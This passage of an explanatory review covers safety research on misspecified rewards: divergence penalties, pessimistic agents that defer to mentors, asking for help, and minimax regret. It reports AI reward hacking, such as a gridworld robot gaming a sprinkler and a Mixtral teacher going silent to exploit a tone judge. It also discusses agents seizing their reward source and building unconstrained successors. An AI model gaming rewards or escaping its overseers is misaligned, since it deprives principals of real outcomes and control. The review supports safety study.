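Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in the traffic simulator and four other environments. In the first, the agent sets lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, and the proxy omits the political cost. In the second, it gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy gives more weight to the cost of insulin than to their health. In the third, a chatbot learns from a small reward model, and a larger one stands in for the true reward. In the fourth, a robot waters tomatoes in a gridworld but gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The table gives the median true reward from five runs, and higher is better.

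| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The fourth column shows the usual practice, a penalty on how far the agent's actions differ from the reference policy's in each state. In the pandemic and glucose environments, this penalty prevented the large losses seen without one, but the agent did no better than the reference policy, within random variation. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time barely differs from the reference policy at any one step, so the penalty stays small even as the patient's glucose gradually moves far outside the healthy range.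 A penalty on how often the agent visits each state captures this change because the states include glucose levels. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot that writes a single response, but they differ for an agent that acts over many steps.

For each penalty, these figures use the strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer who can't measure the true reward could not have found. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem for their own method by training it at several values of *r* and keeping the one with the best worst-case score. Their traffic results are on a different scale, and the worst-case scores are in standard deviations, with the reference policy at zero.

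| Environment | *r* chosen | Reference policy, true reward | Laidlaw's penalty, true reward | Max-min, true reward | Laidlaw's penalty, worst case | Max-min, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (true reward in thousands) | 0.9 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
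| Tomatoes | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Chatbot | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

An ensemble of reward models scored 16.12 on the chatbot task, only slightly above the reference policy. The max-min method beat the reference policy on true reward in every task, and it greatly improved the worst case in the traffic and pandemic tasks. But every worst-case score in the table is negative. Copying the reference policy guarantees zero, so a principal who strictly followed maximin would have copied it. The theorem therefore does not guarantee any of the observed improvements. Either the true rewards were much more favourable than the worst ones in the set, or the training found policies far from the best that the rule allows, and probably both.

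Liu and colleagues get better guarantees in a second version, which considers a smaller set of possible true rewards. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars, with no negative weights. The worst case then rises to 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. These figures use only the features in the proxy reward, and the guarantee failed when the proxy omitted something that mattered. When the researchers evaluated the same policies with the features of the true reward, which include commuting time and political cost, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

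### What the correlation leaves open

Neither theorem applies to states the reference policy never visits. A correlation over the states it does visit puts no restriction on rewards elsewhere, so the opponent can make those rewards arbitrarily low. In principle, the chi-squared distance is infinite for any policy that visits these other states, which should keep the agent away from them.

The researchers have to estimate the distance by training a second network, the *discriminator*, to tell the agent's visits from the reference policy's, and it can miss rare visits. Liu and colleagues found that Laidlaw's agents still strayed into places the reference policy never visits because their discriminators had too little training. In the tomato world, Laidlaw's agent spent about 0.025% of its time in such places and the max-min agent about 0.001%. The worst-case scores above exclude these visits.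 If one of those places could do harm worth a million standard deviations, even the max-min agent's rare visits would lower its score by about 10 standard deviations. In the pandemic and glucose environments, the discriminators detected no such visits, which may only mean that they missed them.

The principal can't observe *r* either, and a wrong value can make the agent do worse than the reference policy. Liu and colleagues trained max-min agents at nine values of *r*, from 0.1 to 0.9, in every environment except the chatbot. The agents beat the reference policy's true reward at five of the nine values for tomatoes, three for the pandemic, three for glucose and two for traffic. In theory, a low *r* means a heavy penalty that keeps the agent close to the reference policy, but at *r* of 0.1 the traffic agent scored −1,428 against the reference policy's −1,004. Caution alone should not lower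 the score that much, so imperfect training is probably part of the cause.

They suggest asking people to judge a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, estimating *r* from the sample and using the lower end of its confidence interval. With 100 independent cases and a sample correlation of 0.8, the interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. At the lower end, the guaranteed gain of 0.2 in the example above shrinks to about 0.02. They also suggest applying minimax regret to *r*.

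A sample also gives little information about rare disasters. Suppose the correlation between the proxy and the true reward would be 0.8 without one harm, which is unrelated to the proxy. The reference policy causes this harm once in 100,000 visits, and each occurrence lowers the true reward by 1,000 standard deviations of the rest of that reward. Including the harm increases the variance of the true reward so much that the correlation falls to about 0.24. A sample of 100 visits would almost certainly contain no such case, so the principal would still believe the correlation was 0.8.

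### Why the usual penalty is weaker

Most developers of language models instead measure distance with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL), which is the average of log *L* over what the agent does. Chi-squared distance is the average of *L* − 1 over the same behaviour, so it gives far more weight to actions that the agent has made much more common. An action that has become a million times as likely counts as about a million towards chi-squared but only 13.8 towards KL.

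The effect on rare catastrophes is large. Suppose again that the reference policy causes a catastrophe in one in 100,000 plans, and that each limit is just high enough to allow a quantilizer with *q* of 1 per cent.

| Limit on the agent | Highest possible chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No plan more than 100 times as likely | 0.1% |
| Chi-squared distance of at most 99 | 3.1% |
| KL of at most log 100, or 4.6 | 46% |

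Developers usually subtract β times KL from the reward instead of setting a fixed limit. The best policy then gives each response its reference probability times *e*^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a trick that the reference policy uses once in 100,000 responses earns 1 and everything else earns 0. With β at 0.1, the trained model uses the trick 18 per cent of the time, and with β at 0.05 it uses it almost every time. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, found this problem when they trained a language model. Once the agent found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, it could ignore the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to stop it kept the agent from learning anything.

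Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a limit on KL divergence from the reference policy can fail completely, however tight it is. They treat the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error, and ask how often the error is extremely large. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any proxy reward target and any KL limit above zero, some policy meets both.

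Suppose the chance that the proxy reward exceeds *x* is 1/*x*³. A reward above a million then has probability 10^−18 under the reference policy. An agent that gets such a reward once in 10,000 tries, and otherwise copies the reference policy, raises its average reward by about 100, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of about 0.003. If it instead gets a reward above a billion once in ten million tries, its average rises by about as much and the KL divergence falls to about 0.000005. When the huge rewards are errors, the principal gains nothing, because the agent's behaviour is otherwise unchanged.

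If error and true utility are both light-tailed and independent, and true utility has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises it without limit. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models by scoring random text and chatbot responses and by searching for inputs with extreme scores. Most of the evidence suggested light tails. The highest-scoring input they found was so unnatural that producing it 1 per cent of the time would add 13.35 to the KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. They warn that future rewards may behave differently, since heavy tails are common in the real world, and that errors are probably not independent of true utility.

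Their argument also applies to quantilizers. A quantilizer selects only outcomes whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. They prove that if the error is independent of true utility and has a much heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings expected true utility back to that of the reference policy. The quantilizer's limit on harm still holds, but the agent is selecting for errors, so the principal gets no benefit from the selection.

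Later work has mostly solved the problem of heavy tails by changing the measure of distance. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves that the average of any error under the new policy is at most √(1 + χ²) times its root mean square under the reference policy. A chi-squared limit of 99 therefore keeps the average error within ten times that root mean square, as long as the error's variance is finite. The variance is finite in the 1/*x*³ example, and the agent's chi-squared distance is far above this limit, at about 10^10 when it aims for a million and 10^13 when it aims for a billion. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a similar result for the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that includes log(1 + χ²). That result rules out unlimited reward inflation for *sub-Weibull* tails,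 a class that includes some heavy tails but not ones as heavy as 1/*x*³.

Other measures of distance can be worse than KL. Cohen and colleagues consider total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved. An agent under such a limit moves as much probability as it can to the actions with the highest proxy reward, even if the reference policy would never take them. A KL limit rules out actions that the reference policy would never take. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) finds that, in training on rewards that a program can check, two common alternatives are also vulnerable to excessive rewards: KL with the policies swapped and the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

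### When the reference policy is an imitation

So far we have assumed that the principal knows how the reference policy behaves. More often, she trusts certain people and has a model trained to imitate them, so she can only keep the agent close to the model. Cohen and colleagues show that this may not keep the agent close to the people. Suppose the people never take some action, but the imitator gives it a small probability because it can't be sure they never would. An agent that matches the imitator exactly then has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the people.

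The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every hypothesis about the people it imitates that a computer program could express and gives shorter programs more weight. For each hypothesis, there is another in which the people behave the same way until some unprecedented event, then do whatever earns the most reward. All the evidence so far fits both equally well, so the imitator can't rule out the second and can only halve its weight for each extra bit in its program. An agent can therefore wait for a simple unprecedented event and then pursue near-maximal reward. Its total KL divergence from the imitator is roughly the number of extra bits in the longer program, however long the agent continues.

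More data hardly helps. New kinds of event become harder to find as the record grows, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest kind that hasn't yet occurred increases extremely slowly. Nobody can run their ideal imitator, so the theorem is a reason for concern about careful prediction in general but can't be used to forecast what any particular system will do.

An experiment with Mixtral tested whether the same pattern occurs in a real model. One copy played a teacher and earned reward when the student, played by another copy, replied in a positive tone. The teacher had a strict total KL budget for each conversation. With a budget of 20, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program that judged tone scored an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Starting to be silent used a lot of the budget, but once both sides had been silent for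 a few turns, the imitator predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none.

The teacher managed this only some of the time with a budget of 10, which roughly corresponds to behaviour that would appear in one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers repeatedly respond to a student with silence even that often. Another language model rated the original model's teaching above the trained teacher's in 85 per cent of comparisons at a budget of 10 and 89 per cent at 20. The silences were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, so a low average KL per word gives little reassurance.

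As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues proposed a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis about the people gives it. If the true hypothesis is among these, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the people do, so an agent within a given KL of the imitator is within the same KL of the people. The probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks for help. This restores the guarantee, but they knew of no practical way to compute such an imitator. Where a catastrophe is possible, they were reluctant to rely on an ensemble of models instead, because it might not cover every plausible hypothesis.

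Later methods are easier to run but have weaker guarantees. Yu and colleagues subtract a penalty for unusual responses from the reward. The penalty must be small for typical responses and large enough elsewhere to keep the adjusted score below the true one, and their mixed results on unfamiliar tasks show that this is hard to achieve. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict how training may change the network instead of what the model does. They found that the network's weights changed direction much more in training runs where the model learned to exploit shortcuts than in clean runs, so they allow only changes that lie within a set of directions taken from clean training. On mathematics problems, the model then began exploiting shortcuts later and its performance was better preserved.

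## Avoiding unprecedented events and deferring to a mentor

An agent that has to stay close to human behaviour has limited room to do better than people. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that pursues reward but, with high probability, will not cause an event that has never happened before. If the disasters a principal fears have never happened in the agent's experience, the agent avoids them without needing a list of them.

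Here, the agent does not know how the world works. A *world-model* is one hypothesis about this. It assigns a probability to each observation and reward, given everything the agent has done and seen so far. The agent applies maximin over world-models instead of rewards.

### How the agent decides

The agent starts with a prior probability *w*(ν) for every world-model ν on a possibly infinite list and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds β. A policy's *pessimistic value* is its lowest expected future reward across the selected models, which Cohen and Hutter scale to lie between 0 and 1. The agent looks for the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

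Suppose a cleaning robot has to get rid of used fluid. It can pour the fluid down a drain or carry it to a depot.

| World-model | Belief | Value of pouring | Value of carrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drain leads to a sewer | 0.93 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| The drain leads to a pond, and rewards stop for good | 0.05 | 0 | 0.6 |
| The robot spills the fluid on the way, and rewards stop for good | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0 |

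If β is 0.9, the robot considers only the first model and pours. If β is 0.95, it must also consider the pond, so it carries the fluid. If β is 0.99, it considers all three models, and both options have a worst case of zero.

In that last case the robot defers to a *mentor*, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent always defers when its best pessimistic value is zero, and it also defers when the mentor might earn much more than it would. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its current beliefs, and calculates what the mentor would earn. It defers if the result exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount. Suppose β is 0.95, so that the robot's pessimistic value is 0.6, and the drawn models predict 0.8 for the mentor. If the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the robot defers one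 time in ten. Without deferring, a pessimistic agent would hardly ever learn about anything new.

### The theorem on precedent

Let *E* be any event that a program can recognise from the record of the agent's actions and observations, within limits on computing time and memory. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (*c_E* × *w*(μ)),

the agent never causes *E* for the first time, however long it runs. Either the mentor takes the action that first brings *E* about, or *E* never happens. Here μ is the true world-model and *w*(μ) its prior probability. The constant *c_E* compares μ with a second model, μ_E, which agrees with μ until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. It is the prior probability of μ_E divided by that of μ.

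Until *E* happens, the two models make identical predictions, so no evidence can change the ratio between their probabilities. The models that the agent leaves out have a total probability below 1 − β, so it cannot leave out μ_E while the probability of μ_E is at least 1 − β. While the agent considers μ_E, any policy whose next action causes *E* has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent chooses a policy with a positive value if there is one, and otherwise asks the mentor.

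The agent can break precedent only if μ_E becomes too improbable to consider, and the true model's probability would have to fall by the same factor as μ_E's. Misleading evidence can cause this, but rarely. By Doob's martingale inequality, the chance that the true model's probability ever falls to 1/*k* of its prior is at most 1/*k*.

Suppose *w*(μ) is 0.1 and *c_E* is 0.01. The prior probability of μ_E is then 0.001. For 99 per cent assurance, the agent must keep considering μ_E until its probability has fallen a hundredfold, to 0.00001, so β must be 0.99999. Lowering β to 0.9999 reduces the assurance to 90 per cent, and at 0.999 the theorem gives no assurance.

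The agent never uses a description of *E*, so the principal does not need one. The proof also implies that the same 99 per cent guarantee holds at once for all events with a *c_E* of at least 0.01, because the agent can fail on any of them only if the probability of μ falls that far.

The designer still needs some idea of how complicated the harm is. If the prior halves a model's probability for each extra bit in its description, an event that takes 20 bits to describe has a *c_E* of about one in a million, and β must be within about a billionth of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest having the mentor take every action at first, which should make the true model more probable. In the example, this could raise *w*(μ) from 0.1 to nearly 1 and let 1 − β be about ten times larger. It would not change *c_E*, because experience without *E* cannot distinguish the two models.

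### Performance in the limit

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's in value, up to an arbitrarily small gap, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. If the mentor's policy kept looking better by some fixed margin, the agent would keep asking with at least some fixed probability. It would then see the results often enough for its most probable models to predict them correctly, and the pessimistic policy could then act as the mentor would without asking.

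The proof gives no bound on how long this takes. A false world-model can agree with the truth for any length of time before it diverges, and the list may contain infinitely many such models. Regret against the best possible policy cannot be bounded for a different reason. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot find out beforehand which is which.

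The comparison with the mentor also starts from the agent's current situation. If the agent has already wrecked its delivery van, it matches a mentor who must continue with a wrecked van. The performance result therefore does not protect against early, irreversible losses, and the principal has to rely on the precedent theorem for that.

Cohen and Hutter expect their agent to outperform many mentors, which is its main advantage over an imitator. They prove this for one example, in which the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, heads earns 1 and tails earns ½, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. For complex tasks, they argue informally that an agent with β at 0.99 could exploit patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real, which people often fail to do. But the worked example above needs a β of 0.99999, and far fewer patterns are that certain.

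### What the guarantee needs

The proof assumes that the list of world-models includes the true one. Cohen and Hutter propose listing every model that a computer could run within given limits, which makes this a mild assumption, but the calculation is then infeasible. A practical system might instead use a few neural networks trained on past data. These would probably not include the true model, and they would be even less likely to include one in which an arbitrary new event ends all reward. Without such models the proof fails, even if the networks predict ordinary events very well.

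The event must also be simple, and whether it is depends on what has happened before. If the PocketOS agent had never deleted anything, "a deletion" would have been a simple unprecedented event, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent would have left the deletion to the mentor. If the agent had routinely deleted test data, the unprecedented event would have been "a deletion of customers' live data", which takes longer to describe and so requires a higher β.

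The theorem does not restrict the mentor, who may cause the catastrophe. Once a mentor's mistake has caused an event *E*, *E* is no longer unprecedented, so the agent loses that reason to avoid repeating it, although "*E* happens a second time" is a new event with its own, smaller constant. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) finds that learning from an expert who sometimes errs slows a Bayesian learner, and that a hostile expert can steer its beliefs.

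Even a careful mentor may complete something the agent began. In the coin example, let *E* be the moment when an outside observer becomes 99 per cent sure that the choices favour heads. This would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice, but it is certain to happen eventually with the agent in charge, because the agent favours heads. The precedent theorem still applies, so when β is high enough, the toss that makes the observer 99 per cent sure is nearly always the mentor's. The agent's earlier choices bring the observer close to that threshold, and an innocent toss by the mentor crosses it. The mentor must therefore be safe in situations that the agent has created, which is a much stronger requirement than being safe in her own work.

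### Good events that have never happened

The argument about μ_E applies equally to a catastrophe and to the first cure for a disease. Cohen and Hutter show that, with the same probability as in the theorem, no unprecedented event of the kind the theorem covers can be useful to the agent, because its pessimistic value is zero afterwards. The agent therefore has one less reason to seize power, but it also has no reason to make a discovery.

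In the courier example, suppose that no courier has ever cut across a lawn. A sufficiently pessimistic agent then takes the Careful plan, even if disturbance is harmless. But if the mentor sometimes takes the Fast plan, that plan has a precedent, and an agent rewarded for task value may take it too, however harmful disturbance is. Avoiding unprecedented events therefore protects against new kinds of harm but not against familiar ones that the reward omits.

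Pessimism might also discourage *wireheading*, in which an agent takes control of the source of its reward. Cohen and Hutter imagine an agent that considers two explanations of its reward, either the number someone types at a keyboard or how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which is true. A pessimistic agent expects little reward from seizing the keyboard, since doing so would not satisfy the operators. They present this as an informal argument, and it assumes that the agent still finds the operator-satisfaction explanation plausible.

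### A large possible loss

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) obtain similar protection without having the agent plan for the worst case among its models. Their agent maximises its average expected reward. The actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward of −*L*, where *L* is large. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, it can gain little from trying something new and could lose a lot.

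A mentor takes over for a step when the best value the agent can expect falls to −1 or below. If the agent assigns probability *p* to a permanent reward of −*L*, its expected value is at most 1 − (*L* + 1)*p*. With *L* at 1,999, it must hand over as soon as *p* reaches 0.1 per cent. The agent's prior covers every environment that a computer program can describe, so it always gives some weight to the possibility that an event that has just happened for the first time will bring −*L* for ever, and it gives more weight to this possibility when the event is simpler.

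Let *K*(*E*) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises *E*. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if *L* is at least 2^(*K*(*E*) + *C*), where *C* is a constant that does not depend on *E*, the agent never causes *E* before a mentor does. This holds with certainty, however probable the true world-model was at the start. The protection fades as *E* recurs, so the agent may cause *E* after mentors have caused it often enough.

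Under the safety rule, the agent defers to the mentor for an average of at most (*L*/(1 − γ)) × ln(1/*w*(μ)) steps over its whole life, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later reward. With *L* at 1,999, γ at 0.99 and *w*(μ) at 0.1, that is about 460,000 steps. Each extra bit in the description of the harm doubles the *L* the principal needs, which also doubles this limit.

To learn, the agent also lets a randomly chosen mentor take over from time to time. This lets Ebtekar and Cohen give a finite-time bound, which the 2020 agent lacked. In the first *T* steps, the number of steps at which the agent's policy is noticeably worse than the best mentor's grows more slowly than *T*^(2/3 + ε), for any small positive ε. As in 2020, the comparison starts from the agent's own position.

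The bound on the total squared shortfall has a good rate but large constants. One of its terms is 6(*L* + 1)²*T*^(2/3). The shortfall at each step cannot exceed 1, so the total cannot exceed *T*, and with *L* at 1,999 the bound is uninformative until *T* passes 10^22. The agent's reliance on mentors also declines slowly. At the millionth step it starts a mentor's turn with a probability of 1 per cent, and each turn lasts about 230 steps when γ is 0.99, so mentors still act about 70 per cent of the time. An actual agent may do much better than the bound, but no experiment has tested this.

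Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent is uncomputable, and that it cannot achieve results its mentors can't if a short program can recognise those results. It might also build a successor that lacks the handcuffs. A mentor who then took over from the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

### Replacing the ideal predictor with a trained one

Any working version has to replace the ideal predictor with a trained one. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, works out how accurate the trained predictor must be for the agent to hand over to the mentor at the same moments. Let *b* be an upper bound on how much the two predictors differ on the probability of any outcome, under any policy the agent might consider. The expected values can then differ by up to (*L* + 1)*b*. A designer can raise the threshold for handing over by that amount to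 ensure that the agent hands over whenever the ideal agent would.

This raises the threshold from −1 to 1 when *L* is 1,999 and *b* is only 0.001. No expected value is above 1, so the agent hands every decision to the mentor. A large *L* protects against more complicated harms, but it also magnifies every error in prediction.

The predictor's errors may be largest in the rare situations where the agent ought to ask the mentor. Suwandi measures a predictor's average error by its KL divergence from the ideal predictor on the training data. If a situation arises in one training episode in 10,000, the error from that point on can be up to 10,000 times the average. A designer who knows only that the average is low therefore knows little about the error in such situations.

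Asking for help at the right moments is not enough for safety either. In one of Suwandi's examples, two worlds are equally likely and each of two actions succeeds in exactly one of them. The ideal agent breaks the tie by taking the first action. An agent whose trained predictor very slightly overrates the second action takes that one instead. Neither agent asks for help, and in the first world the trained agent fails with certainty. The example depends on an exact tie, and the ideal agent fails in the second world, so the example does not contradict Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem. But it shows that a designer has to test what the agent does between requests for help as well as when it asks.

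### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid using beliefs over world-models because they are so hard to compute. They first prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor about a vanishing share of its decisions will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

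The proof uses many kinds of situation, each with its own safe action. Suppose an agent makes a million decisions spread evenly over 10,000 kinds of situation and asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 kinds and is wrong in about half of them, so it makes about 450,000 wrong decisions. If the average risk of catastrophe from a wrong decision is one in 40,000, the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about one in 77,000.

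To do better, the agent needs to apply what it learns in one situation to others. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, and that the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. The agent learns to predict the mentor's action. It takes the predicted action if the mentor has already chosen that action in a sufficiently similar situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. As tasks get longer, the total risk the agent adds to the mentor's and the share of decisions it asks about both go to zero.

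Plaut and colleagues (2025) show that the same method also earns high reward when mistakes are irreversible. They compare the agent with a mentor who started from the same place and made all the decisions, so an agent that ruins its prospects early gets no credit for matching what a mentor could do from that worse position. Their result is stronger than Cohen and Hutter's in this respect. But the agent learns only to act as the mentor would, so nothing in the method leads it to do better. Plaut and colleagues note that earlier work by Vanessa Kosoy (2019) does allow an agent to outperform its mentor. Her agent can approach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, but she assumes a finite number of situations and hypotheses.

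The number of questions the agent asks in the 2025 method grows as *T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)), where *T* is the number of decisions it makes and *n* is the number of quantities needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, an agent that makes a million decisions asks about 32,000 questions if *n* is 1, 534,000 if *n* is 10 and 934,000 if *n* is 100. Plaut and colleagues suggest that data collected in advance could reduce this a lot. They do not consider the method ready for practical use, partly because the agent must measure perfectly how similar two situations are, and it will not ask for help if it mistakes an unfamiliar situation for a familiar one.

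## Minimising the largest regret

Pessimistic agents avoid harm, but they pass up plans that would have turned out well, and their rules don't count these missed gains as losses. For example, maximin keeps the courier at home because *w*, the harm per unit of disturbance, might be 8. If *w* is actually 0, the principal misses a gain of 10. Minimax regret takes such missed gains into account.

The regret of a plan π under a possible true utility *u* is

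R(π, *u*) = max over π′ of *u*(π′) − *u*(π),

where π′ can be any available plan. The agent looks for the plan that achieves

min over π of max over *u* in *U* of R(π, *u*).

If the true utility is in the set *U*, no other plan would have been better for the principal by more than the resulting value, δ. Regret measures how much she gives up for robustness under one particular utility, so the rule keeps the most she might give up as low as possible. Like maximin, the rule in this form helps a principal who doesn't know her own utility, but it requires an agent that follows it and predicts each plan's results correctly.

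The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the rule in 1951, although Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, note that he did not endorse it. It has since gained acceptance. According to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of methods for choosing public policies from data, expected regret is now the standard measure of loss in the theory of that field, though it is not obvious what a given amount of regret means in practice.

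### The courier example under minimax regret

| Plan | Regret if *w* = 0 | If *w* = 3 | If *w* = 8 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Careful | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Fast | 0 | 5 | 22 | 22 |

The agent takes the Careful plan. Finding a plan's largest regret only requires checking the two ends of the range. As *w* changes, the plan's utility follows a straight line and the best available utility follows a curve that bends upwards, so the gap between them is widest at one end.

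The principal can do slightly better by letting the agent choose at random. If it takes the Fast plan with probability *p* and the Careful plan otherwise, its expected regret is 4 − 4*p* when *w* is 0 and 2 + 20*p* when *w* is 8. These are equal when *p* is 1/12, and the largest regret is then 3.67, a third of a unit lower than with the Careful plan alone. For a single delivery, that reduction doesn't seem worth a one in twelve chance of the Fast plan, which leaves her at −22 if *w* is 8.

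Even the Careful plan leaves her at −2 if *w* is 8. Minimax regret limits the value she misses but does not directly limit harm. If doing nothing is possible and worth 0, her expected utility cannot fall below −δ, because otherwise doing nothing would have been better by more than δ. But δ grows with the gains she might miss, so the rule can permit a large harm when a large gain is possible.

The possible harm must also be larger for this rule to stop the agent than for maximin to do so. The next table shows each plan's largest regret for different upper ends of the range, assuming the designer does not choose between plans at random.

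| Highest possible *w* | Nothing | Careful | Fast | Plan chosen | Principal's worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 2 | Fast | 2 |
| 8 | 10 | 4 | 22 | Careful | −2 |
| 14 | 10 | 8 | 46 | Careful | −8 |
| 20 | 10 | 14 | 70 | Nothing | 0 |

Maximin stops the courier once *w* could exceed 6, while minimax regret stops it only once *w* could exceed 16. Minimax regret also depends on the lower end of the range. Learning that *w* is at least 2 would cut the Careful plan's largest regret from 4 to 2, but would make no difference to maximin.

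None of this covers a harm that every utility in the set omits. If any plan might also do up to *H* of such harm, the limit on regret rises from δ to δ + *H*.

### Plans that nobody chooses

Suppose the courier discovers a fourth plan, Bulk, with a task value of 40 and a disturbance of 20. If *w* is 8, Bulk leaves the principal at −120.

| Plan | Regret if *w* = 0 | If *w* = 8 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
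| Nothing | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Careful | 34 | 2 | 34 |
| Fast | 30 | 22 | 30 |
| Bulk | 0 | 120 | 120 |

Among unmixed plans, the agent now takes the Fast plan instead of the Careful one. It never takes the Bulk plan, yet the principal's worst outcome has dropped from −2 to −22. The agent chooses Fast as a compromise, although no value of *w* now makes it the best plan. Bulk beats it when *w* is below 1.875, and Careful beats it when *w* is above 4/3.

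If the agent may choose between plans at random, it does sometimes use the Bulk plan. The best mixture is Careful 79 per cent of the time and Bulk 21 per cent, which gives a largest regret of 26.8. If *w* is 8, the principal's expected utility is then −26.8.

In *Games Against Nature*, Milnor (1951) examined rules of this kind by listing conditions a sensible rule might meet. One of them, row adjunction, requires that a new option not change how the rule ranks the old ones. Minimax regret breaks this condition, but maximin meets it, since a new option can change maximin's choice only by being chosen.

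Some people think regret should depend on the menu of options, because what you miss depends on what you could have had. But when an AI agent invents its own plans, considering a reckless plan that it would never carry out can lead it to choose a more harmful one than it otherwise would. The designer could exclude the plans she would forbid anyway before the agent compares the rest, but she would need another rule to identify them.

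### Constants and scale

Minimax regret satisfies another classic condition that maximin violates, which TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) call *bonus invariance*. A bonus or penalty that doesn't depend on what you do shouldn't change your choice. Adding 20 to one of the courier utilities changed maximin's choice. Regret is the difference between two scores under the same utility, so a constant added to that utility cancels.

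| Utility | Regret of Nothing | Of Careful | Of Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| *w* = 5 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| *w* = 5, with 20 added | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| *w* = 0, multiplied by 10 | 100 | 40 | 0 |

If the agent uses the first row and either the second or the third, it takes the Careful plan. If it uses the second and fourth rows, the plans' largest regrets are 100, 40 and 11, so it takes the Fast plan. Multiplying a utility by 10 doesn't change how it ranks the plans, but it makes its regrets ten times as large.

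Minimax regret therefore suits reward models learned from human comparisons in one respect, because those comparisons leave a constant undetermined for each prompt. But it still needs a common scale, and a reward model with a wide spread of scores will outweigh the others. The formal case for the rule also requires a common scale when the unknown state is the principal's own utility. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that Milnor's conditions single out maximin only if the payoffs possible in different states of the world overlap, and that the case for minimax regret depends on overlap in a similar way. The principal can't tell whether the payoffs overlap until she has put the utilities on one scale.

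### Finding the policy

The courier's three plans fit in a small table, but an agent that acts over many steps has too many policies to list. Regan and Boutilier work with a *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which an agent moves between states and earns a reward for each action, depending on the state. They know how each action changes the state but not what reward it earns. They call their utility set the *feasible set*, and it might, for example, limit the reward for a certain action to between −3 and 1.

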